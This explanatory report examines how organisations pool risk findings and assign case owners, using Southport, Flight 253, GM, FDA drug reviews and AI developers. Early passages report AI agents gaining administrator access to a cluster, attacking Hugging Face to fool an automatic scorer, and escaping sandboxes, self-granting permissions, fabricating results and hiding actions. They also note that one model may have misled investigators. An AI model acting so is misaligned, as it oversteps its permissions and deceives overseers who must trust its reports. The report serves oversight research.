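OpenAI chose the dates covered by the agreement, which left out the message boards that agents had used since May and the days after 13 July, when by OpenAI's account agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the quality of the company's own investigation.

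Critics called the team too small and the scope too narrow. Some objected that OpenAI could redact the text and that METR and Redwood depend on the company's goodwill for future access. The investigators were not paid, but OpenAI covered their use of AI models for the analysis, which METR valued at about $400,000. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the breach. The investigators said they could not rule out that it had misled them and were not confident they would have noticed.

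In OpenAI's defence, no law required it to let outsiders investigate. Greenblatt calls the release of transcripts with raw reasoning an excellent precedent. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. This investigation corrected an important misconception, that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers, and most of those that gave a reason were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

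A company that believed the first explanation might have focused on guarding the answers, which would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking. The report is therefore useful evidence of what the agents did that week and why, though the AI-assisted analysis leaves some doubt. It is not evidence that OpenAI's safeguards now work, because the investigators had agreed not to examine them.

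### What do rival developers tell each other?

One developer may see a fault months before another builds a model with the same fault. In March 2025, all the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share such information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told a congressional subcommittee that the Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

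The agreement covers three kinds of information, as described in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*:

- vulnerabilities, such as a wording that gets past a model's safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the ability to act autonomously.

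The Frontier Model Forum reports that members have shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards) and safety protocols. It does not report how often they did so, or whether anyone delayed a release as a result. Sharing is voluntary. The full text of the agreement is not public, as the online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

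The published categories fit some risk signals better than others. A model's habit of deceiving its users is neither an outside threat nor obviously a capability, although a company could report it under autonomy. The agreement also gave OpenAI no channel to Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked, because Hugging Face is not a member. Companies may reasonably worry that rivals will use a disclosed flaw in their marketing or that plaintiffs will cite it in a complaint. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer legal frameworks and protections to encourage sharing.

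Developers can also share information with an outsider who compares it for them. METR did this for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which it describes as the first cross-industry assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside companies will act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and much non-public information. METR also used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure (METR, 2026). Each company received its own private report, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

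The public report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some escaped from sandboxes, gave themselves extra permissions or made up results, and some tried to hide what they had done. A company that had seen only its own cases might have treated them as oddities of one model, but reading about similar cases elsewhere would make that harder. The count does not show which company has the worst problem, because a developer that monitors its agents more closely will find more incidents.

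### Three ways to arrange access

A developer has to decide who may read which findings. The simplest option is to let everyone see everything. Another is to give one cleared person access to every team's full evidence, similar to the access METR had across four companies. A third is for teams to share their conclusions with enough detail for others to weigh them, and keep the dangerous parts in a restricted file.

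| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everything | Anyone may spot a connection | Leaks, loss of privacy and too much to read |
| One cleared person sees everything | Few people hold the secrets | The person may overlook a connection, be away or lack the expertise |
| Teams share conclusions with supporting detail | Colleagues can combine findings without the dangerous parts | The writer may leave out the fact that another team needs |

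The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. Suppose each person who can open a finding has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of a leak that year is then 0.1 percent with one reader, about 2 percent with 20, and about 63 percent with 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). This invented example shows why a company might share instructions for an attack with far fewer people than a complaint about flattery.

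The search for Mihdhar shows the value and the risks of relying on one cleared person. The FBI analyst on loan to the CIA made the connection that everyone else had missed, but it took her four weeks of spare time. The CIA official had read much the same material in May and drawn a different conclusion. A company that takes this approach should give the person enough paid time for the work, and preferably appoint a second reader from another field.

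For most findings, the third design seems best. It reduces the loss of information that Chu and Shen found when AI agents exchanged only probabilities. For example, a security team could write that in three of 50 runs the model left a test network through a flaw in the package server, that the method is in a restricted file, and that a named engineer can answer questions. An alignment researcher who has seen the same model search for passwords can then see that the two findings are related, without learning how to carry out the attack.

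The CIA also used a version of this design, and it failed. It sent other agencies reports of its interviews with the source who recognised Khallad, but recorded that identification only in internal files, which FBI investigators could not open. The CIA officer who handled the source may not have realised that the identification mattered. A developer could guard against this by having a cleared person regularly compare the full files with what the teams have shared. The agents in New York asked about the photographs, but nobody in the room had a duty to find out the answer. Readers' requests for restricted detail should therefore go to a named person who must grant or refuse each one by a set date.

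## Why does a case need an owner?

A rule that lets colleagues request restricted findings is useful only if somebody makes the request. Most reviewers are busy with their own tests, and each can assume that someone else is reading the shared database, so one person needs to be responsible for the case. This owner keeps its whole history, including findings that seemed trivial at the time, asks for missing facts, and is supposed to notice if a series of small events is getting worse. Referring the case to somebody else doesn't end the owner's duty.

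Suppose a tester records that a model has searched a test machine for passwords.

| | What happens to the finding |
|---|---|
| Shared database | It stays there until somebody looks it up |
| Chair of the weekly review meeting | Puts it on the agenda and moves on when the time is up |
| Decision-maker | Weighs it on the day of the release decision, if it is in the papers |
| Case owner | Finds that another team saw the same behaviour in an earlier version, asks what the model can now reach, and keeps the question open until somebody answers it |

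One person can hold several of these roles, but it is usually better to separate the owner from the decision-maker. An executive who decides on many releases has no time to follow up on every unresolved issue. The owner needs enough authority to make other teams answer, but doesn't need the authority to decide on the release.

### Southport, 2019 to 2024

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old with a knife attacked a children's dance and yoga class in Southport, in north-west England. He murdered three young girls: Alice da Silva Aguiar, Bebe King and Elsie Dot Stancombe. He also wounded ten people, eight of them children. Sixteen more survivors have lasting psychological injuries.

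Public services had known for almost five years before the Southport attack that its perpetrator might kill someone. The Southport Inquiry's *Phase 1 report* (2026), by the retired judge Sir Adrian Fulford, calls him AR and traces what those services did.

In October 2019, when AR was 13, he told the helpline Childline that he wanted to kill a pupil who he believed had bullied him. Police officers visited him that night, and he admitted taking a knife to school about ten times. The school excluded him. On 11 December he went back with a hockey stick and a kitchen knife, failed to reach the boy he was looking for, and attacked another pupil with the stick. Fulford considers that this put AR's wish to inflict severe harm beyond doubt, and found nothing in the following years to suggest the danger had diminished.

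Six services had dealt with AR by early 2020, and each had a reason to stop.

| Service | What it did | How its involvement ended |
|---|---|---|
| Lancashire police | Visited AR in October 2019 and alerted the council's safeguarding hub | Repeatedly treated its role as complete once it had made a referral |
| Child mental health service | Received a referral from his school in October, and assessed him in December | Closed the first referral after two days, and the case again by March 2020, having found no serious mental illness |
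| Prevent, the national programme to stop people becoming terrorists | Visited him after his new school referred him in December | Closed the case on 31 January 2020 because it saw no terrorism concern and other agencies were in place |
| Council children's social care | Chaired meetings of all the agencies and assessed the family | Passed the case down to a voluntary family support service on 4 March 2020 |
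| Forensic mental health service, which specialises in young people who may be dangerous | Hosted a meeting in January 2020 | Closed the case on 9 March 2020, saying it could add little until AR's autism assessment was complete |
| Youth justice service | Supervised him under a court order from February 2020 | Closed the case in January 2021, when the order expired |

Several of these reasons depended on somebody else acting. The police relied on the council's hub, which passed the case to family support in October 2019. A manager's note, read out at a hearing of the Southport Inquiry (2025), gives part of the reason: "The police have dealt with this." Prevent relied on the other agencies. The forensic service left the choice of therapy to the child mental health service, which identified no further action for itself.

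AR's autism diagnosis came at the end of December 2020, more than nine months after the forensic service had closed his case. A case owner would have noted the date and taken the result back to the forensic service. In April 2022, after AR had carried a knife again, the mental health service still did not refer him back.

The agencies met, and each meeting had a chair. On 6 January 2020 they agreed that AR himself was not at risk of serious harm, which was the main question in a child protection process. On 21 January they discussed who should assess the risk he posed to others, but did not name a lead agency. Someone suggested that The Acorns School, which had taken him after his exclusion, had been left "holding the baby". The chairs had no duty to pursue the unanswered question after the meetings.

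AR also had many named workers, including four successive case managers in the child mental health service. Each handled their own service's work with him, but none had the job of following what the police, the schools and the council knew.

### How the warnings faded

With nobody keeping the whole history, each new worker started from whatever had reached their own files.

| Fact | What happened to it |
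|---|---|
| In October 2019 AR said he would have used the knife he took to school | The youth justice worker who assessed him in March 2020 apparently did not know |
| A school computer log from November 2019 showed searches for a school shooting and gory injuries | No police force received it until after the 2024 attack |
| The forensic service had written letters about his risk | The mental health service received copies in May 2020, but nobody scanned them into his patient record |
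| He assaulted his father in January 2021 | Two council teams recorded it, but by August the council had lost sight of it while investigating AR's complaint that his father was violent |
| The Acorns School sent his safeguarding file to his next school in March 2022 | Staff there did not open it until after the attack |

Each loss made later events look less serious. In March 2020 a youth justice worker rated AR's risk of causing serious harm as medium, and that December a colleague rated it as low. In February 2024 a mental health case manager entered "none" on a form that asked whether he posed a risk to others. The March 2020 rating had relied heavily on his lack of opportunity to hurt anyone while he was out of school, so somebody should have revised it when he returned.

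The same thing happened when staff changed. The doctor who took over from AR's psychiatrist in 2022 told the Southport Inquiry (2025) that the handover took half an hour or so at most. That August the doctor saw AR without knowing most of his history of violence, and noted no evidence that he had thoughts of harming others.

The consequences were clearest on 17 March 2022, when AR went missing three days after the family support service had closed his case. Police found him on a bus with a kitchen knife. He told them he had intended to stab someone, and mentioned making poison. The two probationary constables who dealt with him knew very little about his past. They took him home, and the police put the incident down to his mental health. The council's hub received a high-risk referral the next day, tried to contact his mother, and closed the case when she did not respond. His psychiatrist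 learnt about the knife, but nobody told her about the threat to stab someone or the poison.

According to the Southport Inquiry, officers who knew AR's history would have arrested him that day and very probably searched his home. There they would have found a terrorist manual on his computer and castor seeds he had bought to make ricin, a poison.

### Why did nobody take the case?

Fulford asked suitably placed witnesses who had been responsible for the risk AR posed, and got no consistent answer. Only the youth justice service accepted any responsibility, and only for assessing the risk while its court order lasted. He describes an "inappropriate merry-go-round of referrals, assessments, case-closures and 'hand-offs'", and calls the failure to accept responsibility the most important conclusion of his first report.

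He doesn't put this down to lazy staff, as he thinks they all acted in good faith and a few were outstanding. But none of the existing arrangements suited the case. Prevent dealt with terrorism, child protection dealt with harm to the child, and family support dealt mostly with parenting. A boy who might kill other people for no clear ideological reason didn't fit any of them. An owner in any of these systems would have needed a wider remit as well as more determination.

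The Acorns School came closest to acting as the case's owner. It referred AR to Prevent three times, asked for a joint assessment of the risk he posed, and wrote in December 2019 that he might "fall through the cracks" because he lived in one area and had a doctor in another. Its record was imperfect, since it held the computer log that the police did not receive until after the attack. But the main obstacle was that a school could not make the police or the health service reply, or stop them from closing their files.

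AR and his parents could also end a service's involvement. The family support service needed consent, and AR's father refused to let it share an assessment with the youth justice service. The family support service closed the case in September 2023, mainly because AR would not engage. This is a normal reason for a voluntary service to stop. An owner responsible for the public's safety would have had to treat AR's withdrawal as a loss of information and look for another way to get it.

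The child mental health service formally closed AR's case on 23 July 2024, six days before the attack. On 22 July, his father had stopped him from taking a taxi to his old school, which AR apparently meant to attack, and had told no agency. Fulford concludes that the attack would not have happened if the parents had reported what they knew. He also thinks it highly likely that proper arrangements from December 2019 would have prevented it.

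### A single responsible body

Fulford wants one agency or structure to record and monitor such cases, coordinate the work of other agencies and hold them to account. It could be an existing agency that takes the lead, a joint body like the one that manages dangerous offenders after prison, or a new agency. He adds that it would most likely need an identified individual. One doctor proposed a single system that would let public agencies read each other's records. Fulford thinks this is probably unachievable and prefers a shared risk assessment controlled by the responsible agency. He leaves the design of the agency or structure and the risk assessment to a second phase of the inquiry.

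In July 2026 the government agreed with all 67 of the inquiry's recommendations, according to the Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026). It has not yet chosen an owner. A new taskforce is examining how agencies decide who owns a risk, especially when a case moves between them. The inquiry's second report is due in spring 2027.

Some changes have come sooner. A legal duty to share information relevant to a child's welfare was due to begin in September 2026. Families who need help from social services are to get a lead practitioner, who stays with them from the first contact or assessment. A senior police officer must now approve the closure of any repeat referral to Prevent, and is meant to consider the whole history. But supervisors had already approved all three closures in AR's case, so the extra approval will help only if the officer reads the earlier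 files.

The lead practitioner is the closest of these to a case owner, but the role is part of a system that focuses on harm to the child. The Home Office accepts that this system did not adequately consider harm to others, and the government has been consulting on how to change the guidance.

The second phase of the Southport inquiry began two weeks of seminar-style hearings on 8 September (Barlow, 2026, *Families hope second phase of Southport inquiry will bring change*). In October, the inquiry heard that councils need guidance on people prone to violence, so that they don't have to decide whether someone is a potential terrorist (Merrick, 2026, *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance*). Without such guidance, a council has to categorise a person before it knows who should take the case.

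### Flight 253: shared information and no follow-through

Better sharing does not necessarily give a case an owner. After the September 11 attacks, the United States loosened its rules on sharing intelligence and created the National Counterterrorism Center to combine reports. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab nevertheless boarded Northwest Airlines Flight 253 from Amsterdam on 25 December 2009 with explosives in his underwear. He tried to set them off as the plane approached Detroit, but they caught fire without exploding properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

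In November 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab's father went to the American embassy in Nigeria to warn that his son was under the influence of extremists in Yemen. Intelligence agencies also had fragments of information about a plot by al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch. The White House's *Summary of the White House Review of the December 25, 2009 Attempted Terrorist Attack* (2010) found that the government had enough information to potentially stop him. Analysts had access to this information but did not connect it.

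The review found that nobody had taken responsibility for following up the threat. Agencies had no working process for tracking reports of a threat and what each agency had done about it. Several groups of analysts could have searched for more about the father's warning, and each could reasonably assume that another group was doing so. The reforms had deliberately given more than one agency the task of analysing terrorism. A second team can catch what the first misses, but having two can also make both feel less responsible.

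State Department staff misspelt Abdulmutallab's name when they looked him up, and so believed that he had no valid American visa. A case owner would have had a reason to check again and might have caught the error. Even then, according to the review, officials would have revoked the visa only if analysts had also connected him with the intelligence from Yemen and put him on a watchlist.

President Obama ordered the intelligence agencies to assign specific responsibility for investigating every lead on high-priority threats. This gave each lead an owner, but only after somebody had judged the threat to be a high priority, and a father's worry about his son might not have been judged one.

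### General Motors and the wrong label

Anton Valukas, a lawyer hired by General Motors (GM), described a slower failure in his *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch Recalls* (2014). The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position, which stalled the engine and disabled the power steering and airbags.

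By the time the Cobalt went on sale in 2004, GM's engineers knew it could stall this way. They labelled the fault a customer convenience issue, reasoning that a driver could still steer and brake, though with more effort. They did not realise the airbags would fail too.

The label engineers gave the problem determined who dealt with it. Committees that handled convenience faults weighed the cost of a repair against its benefits and rejected proposed fixes because they saw no acceptable business case. If the engineers had called the problem a safety defect, cost would have mattered far less, and the case would have gone to the people who decided on recalls.

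Meanwhile, other GM staff were trying to find out why airbags had failed to open in some Cobalt crashes. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper suggested in a crash report that the position of the ignition switch might be the cause. GM had a copy in its files, but its investigators did not use it. The company began the recall in February 2014, and a compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

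Committee after committee considered the switch, and Valukas often could not tell from their records who had made a decision. He wrote that nobody took responsibility for the problem, although everyone had a duty to solve it. Employees described the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that someone else was responsible.

GM did have an engineer in charge of the switch as a part. He had approved it even though it turned more easily than GM's own specification allowed. In 2006 he approved a stronger version without changing the part number. Investigators later compared cars from different years, assumed the switches were identical, and could not explain why the newer cars had fewer problems. The engineer knew the part had changed, but he also had a reason not to draw attention to it. A case owner should be someone who has no such reason to avoid the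 answer.

The Southport agencies made a similar mistake with labels. Once police officers saw AR's behaviour as a mental health problem, they looked to doctors, who found no serious mental illness to treat. An owner needs the power to question the first label because it often determines which experts see the case.

### Would an owner have made the difference?

All three inquiries began with a disaster or a near miss and looked back for the point where someone could have prevented it. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff showed how knowing the outcome distorts such judgements. He gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34 percent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57 percent.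 Knowing the outcome also changed which facts people considered relevant.

A reader of AR's chronology already knows the outcome, like the people who knew the result. The agencies were dealing with many other worrying children, and the inquiry's first report includes no count of those who had similar records but never killed anyone. Fulford's view that proper arrangements would very probably have prevented the attack is therefore less certain than his account of what the agencies did.

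His finding on ownership depends less on hindsight. The Acorns School put its warning in writing in December 2019, and the agencies met in January 2020 without naming a lead. Anyone reading the records at the time could have seen that there was no lead, whatever AR went on to do. The same is true of Valukas's finding that GM's committees left no clear record of who had decided.

We can't tell from failures alone whether case owners prevent disasters. Organisations that assign case owners have disasters too, and some without owners avoid trouble through luck or good habits. A fair comparison would need similar cases with and without an owner, including ones that ended well.

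Having an owner can also cause delays. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and answering times, if an owner can answer ten questions a week and receives nine, each question waits an average of 1/(10 − 9), or one week, for an answer. If the owner receives 9.8 questions a week, the average wait is 1/(10 − 9.8), or five weeks. A small increase in an owner's workload can therefore hold up every team that is waiting for an answer.

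A single owner may also keep making the same mistake. The same counter-terrorism officer assessed all three of AR's referrals to Prevent, and each assessment ended in closure. The government now accepts that police should have considered his cumulative risk at the second and third referrals. An owner who has already judged a case harmless may read new facts in that light. An owner can also grow too close to the people under review, or start to want the product released after months of working on it. A second person should therefore review any decision to close a case, preferably somebody who took no part in the earlier judgements.

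### What do evaluations of similar schemes show?

Health and social services have tested having one worker coordinate help from several agencies. Marshall and colleagues (1998) reviewed randomised trials of this approach in *Case management for people with severe mental disorders*. Patients with a case manager were more likely to stay in contact with services, but roughly twice as many went into hospital, and there was little evidence that their mental health improved. The extra admissions may mean that case managers noticed relapses others would have missed, or that the scheme did not help people stay well. Either way, services lost track of fewer patients, and losing track of someone is the failure most like the one in Southport.

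*Long-Term Effects of a System of Care on Children and Adolescents* (Bickman, Noser and Summerfelt, 1999) reports a trial in Stark County, Ohio, that randomly assigned families to a coordinated mental health system or to the usual services. Children in the coordinated system received more care, including case management, but their symptoms and everyday functioning improved no more than those of the other children. A coordinator can get someone to the right service, but the benefit depends on how effective that service is.

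England tried the idea on a much larger scale in its Troubled Families Programme, which gave families with several problems a key worker and one plan. *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme* (Day and colleagues, 2016) found no consistent evidence that the first version had any significant effect on jobs, school attendance or child welfare. The government's 2019 evaluation of a later version was more favourable. About two years after families joined, 1.7 percent of their children were in care, compared with 2.5 percent in a matched comparison group, and fewer adults and teenagers had gone to prison. The families were not randomly assigned, so some of the gap may come from differences that the matching missed.

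None of these studies can show whether an owner prevents rare disasters. Suppose one in 10,000 high-risk cases ends in a killing and an owner would halve that rate. A trial would need about 470,000 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No country could run such a trial, and no AI developer will have that many releases. An organisation can still measure the steps in between, such as how long questions stay unanswered, how often a new team receives the full history, and how many closed cases it later has to reopen.

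## How does multidisciplinary review produce one decision?

After a case owner gathers every team's findings, someone still has to decide whether to approve the release. At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), one person brings together the reviews of each new drug, and an official with the authority to approve the drug signs the decision. The FDA publishes much of its reasoning, so outsiders can partly judge how well its staff combined the evidence.

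### Six reviews and one signature

A company that wants to sell a new drug sends the FDA its trial results, animal studies and manufacturing data. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. Jambhekar (2020) lists six reviews that follow: medical, statistical, pharmacology, biopharmaceutical, chemistry and microbiology. The medical reviewers weigh benefits against harms in patients, and the statisticians check whether the trials support the company's claims. The pharmacology review includes toxicology in animals. Biopharmaceutical reviewers study how the drug reaches the bloodstream, and the chemists and microbiologists examine how the company makes the drug.

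Suppose three of these reviewers each find a small problem with a drug. The toxicologist sees liver damage in rats, but only at five times the human exposure. A colleague who studies blood levels finds that patients with weak kidneys have six times the usual amount of the drug in their blood. The medical reviewer notices two abnormal liver tests among 1,000 patients. Each could reasonably write "acceptable". Someone who had all three findings would ask whether those two patients had weak kidneys, and could check the trial records.

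At FDA, that question should come up in a joint meeting of the reviewers. According to slides from DIA, an association for people who develop drugs, a cross-discipline team leader and a project manager run the review together. They make sure reviewers keep a shared list of issues up to date, and they draw the agenda for each joint meeting from it. The number of meetings depends on what the reviewers find. If reviewers pool their findings at all, they do it in these meetings, because they have usually stopped looking for connections by the time an official signs.

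The team then writes an integrated review. At an October 2020 workshop, FDA said that its older, separate reviews repeated one another and did little to make the disciplines work together. The new integrated review has three parts.

| Part | Main contents | Disagreement a reader can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | The decision, the reasons, and the balance of benefit and risk | The main scientific differences, in outline |
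| Interdisciplinary assessment | The key issues for safety and effectiveness | Differences between reviewers, and how the team dealt with them |
| Additional analyses | Detailed work by each discipline | Formal dissents from the findings or the decision |

A reviewer can have doubts without wanting to dissent. Outsiders at the workshop gave the example of a reviewer who is sceptical of a company's explanation for missing data. FDA would not treat that as a dissent, so it might never appear in the document. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Integrated Review Doc* reported that some commentators also feared groupthink and wanted FDA to keep publishing each discipline's own comments. Their concern was reasonable, because readers of a jointly written conclusion cannot tell whether six people reached it separately or five followed the sixth.

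Before FDA acts on an application, staff compile the documents and circulate them to the review team and the official who will sign. FDA's *Equal Voice* (2025), the drug centre's decision-making policy, requires one designated decision-maker for each decision. That person must seek the views of every relevant discipline, but may give some more weight than others. This is sensible, since a microbiologist's opinion should count for more on sterile vials than on memory tests, but it also lets the decision-maker give little weight to whichever discipline objects. As a safeguard, decision-makers must explain why they disagree with a discipline, leave time for a challenge, and write a memorandum on how they considered any differences.

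FDA hopes to reach what it calls alignment, where people support a decision because they think the process was fair, even if they would have decided differently. Reviewers who cannot support a decision have three formal ways to appeal. They can take the dispute up their own chain of management, or have managers from all the disciplines involved consider it. In the most serious cases, they can go straight to the head of the drug centre, who appoints a chairperson to choose and lead a small panel. Whoever decides the appeal should also sign the decision on the drug, so that one person has both the authority and the responsibility.

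In an appeal, reviewers may rely only on material that the original decision-maker could have considered, and FDA counts a new analysis of old data as new material. A statistician who thinks of a better test after being overruled must therefore take it back to the original decision-maker. This gives the decision-maker a fair chance to reconsider, but it takes time.

### Aducanumab: two readings of the same trials

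Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two trials of identical design, Study 301 and Study 302, and stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. Fuller data then gave conflicting results. Compared with patients on placebo, those on the high dose declined 22 percent less in Study 302, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale, but 2 percent more in Study 301.

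FDA's clinical reviewers accepted Study 302 as the primary evidence that Aduhelm worked, according to Endpoints News' *'Biased and misleading'*. Tristan Massie, the statistical reviewer, found "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing", as quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. He argued that an unusually poor result in the placebo group could explain the apparent benefit. Peter Stein, who ran FDA's Office of New Drugs, challenged that explanation, according to Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval*.

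Because the two sides had the same data, nobody could settle the matter by multiplying likelihood ratios as if each side had made a separate observation. They needed the statisticians in the discussion to work out why two identical trials had produced conflicting results, and whether to trust an explanation found after seeing those results.

*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, describes a working group that FDA and Biogen set up to reanalyse the Aduhelm trials together. FDA's statisticians took part only at the start. Massie, the statistical reviewer, attended the first meeting in July 2019 and told colleagues that September that the evidence did not meet FDA's standard. From about October, after raising concerns, the statisticians were no longer invited to the working group and had no say in the final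 details of its models, though they repeated their reservations in formal meetings with Biogen.

FDA and Biogen wrote one document together for the committee of outside experts that FDA consulted in November 2020. FDA normally gives such committees separate papers from the company and from its own reviewers. It had used a joint document only nine times before, all for cancer drugs. The cancer office had first made sure that its reviewers agreed, but the neuroscience office had not, and it sent the statisticians a draft two or three days before their comments were due. In October the neuroscience office's director, Billy Dunn, decided that there was no time to resolve the disagreement without postponing the committee meeting.

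*Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (Dunn, 2021) reports that the outside experts rejected Study 302 as primary evidence of effectiveness, with ten voting against and one uncertain. In spring 2021 a council of senior FDA staff also gave unfavourable feedback on a standard approval. Within three weeks, officials had turned to accelerated approval instead.

| | Question they considered | Answer |
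|---|---|---|
| Outside committee, November 2020 | Does Study 302 show that patients benefit? | Ten said no, one was uncertain |
| Senior council, March and April 2021 | Should FDA give a standard approval? | Unfavourable |
| Briefing for the head of the drug centre, 26 April 2021 | Does removing amyloid justify accelerated approval? | Several senior officials said yes; the director of biostatistics said no |

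Accelerated approval lets FDA rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab had clearly reduced amyloid in both trials, so the trials' conflicting results on memory and daily life no longer decided the outcome. FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021. The director of biostatistics had dissented, arguing that the evidence was too weak for any kind of approval.

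The new route depended on whether less amyloid meant slower decline, and FDA had not asked the outside committee or the senior council that question. Dunn had told the committee in November that FDA was not using amyloid as a surrogate. FDA's 2018 guidance, still in force, said there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for doing so. Officials changed the question after both groups had given their answers, though the law did not require them to ask either group again.

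### How FDA defended the decision

In *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*, Patrizia Cavazzoni, the head of FDA's drug centre, acknowledged that the data left doubts about the drug's benefit. She argued that FDA had set up accelerated approval for such cases, in which a disease is serious, patients lack good treatments, and FDA expects a benefit but cannot yet be sure of it. Biogen would have to run another trial, and FDA could withdraw the drug if that trial failed. According to BioPharma Dive, Stein accepted that the clinical evidence fell short of what a standard approval requires, but he stressed that patients had a fatal disease and were desperate for something to delay it.

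FDA also told the congressional investigators that it had drawn on data about two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab. Some of the data had appeared after the outside committee met, which was a good reason to reopen the question and to show the committee the new evidence.

Cavazzoni wrote later that June, in a letter quoted by The Hospitalist, that "every opinion was heard". The public file partly supports her, since it includes the statisticians' objections. But FDA's internal review, finished eight days before the approval, had found that managers did not deal with the dispute early enough and that the joint document was inappropriate given the disagreement. The same review found nothing improper in FDA's contacts with Biogen before the company applied, although it could not establish the number of contacts. The congressional staff counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial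 email exchanges in a year.

Dickson, Hennessey and colleagues (2023), in *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space*, blame the wide disagreement between the clinical and statistical reviews for polarising the committee. They think the later success of lecanemab, which slowed decline in a 2022 trial, allows a calmer look at aducanumab. But gantenerumab, another antibody against amyloid, failed in two trials that year. Biogen gave up aducanumab in 2024 and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit, so nobody knows whether Massie or the clinical reviewers read the data correctly, but the process was flawed either way.

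The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) looked for similar problems in 24 accelerated approvals. Its report, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), identified three drugs that FDA had approved despite concerns from its own reviewers, its advisers or both. Two have left the market. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) notes that the investigators found no malfeasance or systemic failure. HHS OIG recommended that FDA define which applications must go to its council on accelerated approval. FDA refused, and HHS OIG closed the recommendation in May 2026 without any change. FDA did act on a second recommendation, to keep better records of its meetings with companies.

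### Rofecoxib and the office that watched

Pooling can also fail after approval, when warnings go to the same people who approved the product. FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, in 1999. In a large trial the next year, about 0.4 percent of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen might protect the heart, which would make rofecoxib look worse than it was. The trial could not rule that out because it had no placebo group. FDA added information about heart risks to the label in 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial with a placebo group found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients who took rofecoxib.

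FDA had a separate office that studied the safety of drugs already on sale. That November, David Graham, a scientist in that office, told a Senate committee that managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions about rofecoxib. He said the office that had approved a drug was often the main obstacle to acting on its dangers. FDA's leaders disputed his account.

In *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, found that the Office of New Drugs had more authority, more money and a more formal role than the safety office. The safety staff mostly gave advice, and the office that had approved the drug decided what to do with it. The institute recommended adding a member of the safety office to each review team and giving the two offices joint authority over safety measures after approval.

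An approving office has a good claim to take part, because it knows the trials best and can judge whether a new risk outweighs the benefit. But it also has to decide whether its own earlier judgement was wrong. Joint authority would still draw on the office's knowledge without letting it settle that question alone, though the two offices would need a rule for disagreements. An AI developer has the same problem if the team that argued for a release also decides which user complaints are serious.

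### What happens at a cancer conference?

Many hospitals hold regular meetings, often called tumour boards, to discuss cancer patients. Surgeons, cancer physicians, radiologists, pathologists and nurses review each patient's scans, tissue samples and history, then recommend a treatment. Researchers can compare the treatment plans from before and after the meeting, so tumour boards are one of the few forms of pooling with a measurable result.

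*Changes in surgical management resulting from case review at a breast cancer multidisciplinary tumor board* (Newman, Guest and colleagues, 2006) reports on 149 women whose doctors had referred them to one American centre. The multidisciplinary board recommended a different surgical plan for 77 of them (52 percent).

| Source of the change in surgical plan | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| A specialist reread the scans | 11% |
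| A specialist re-examined the tissue | 9% |
| The doctors discussed the case, with no new reading of scans or tissue | 34% |

The categories overlap slightly. About a third of the women received a different recommendation because doctors talked to one another, although some of that may reflect greater expertise at the centre and have little to do with the meeting. *Quality of Care Management Decisions by Multidisciplinary Cancer Teams*, a systematic review by Lamb, Brown and colleagues (2011), found that conferences changed between 2 and 52 percent of plans, so the 52 percent is an extreme result.

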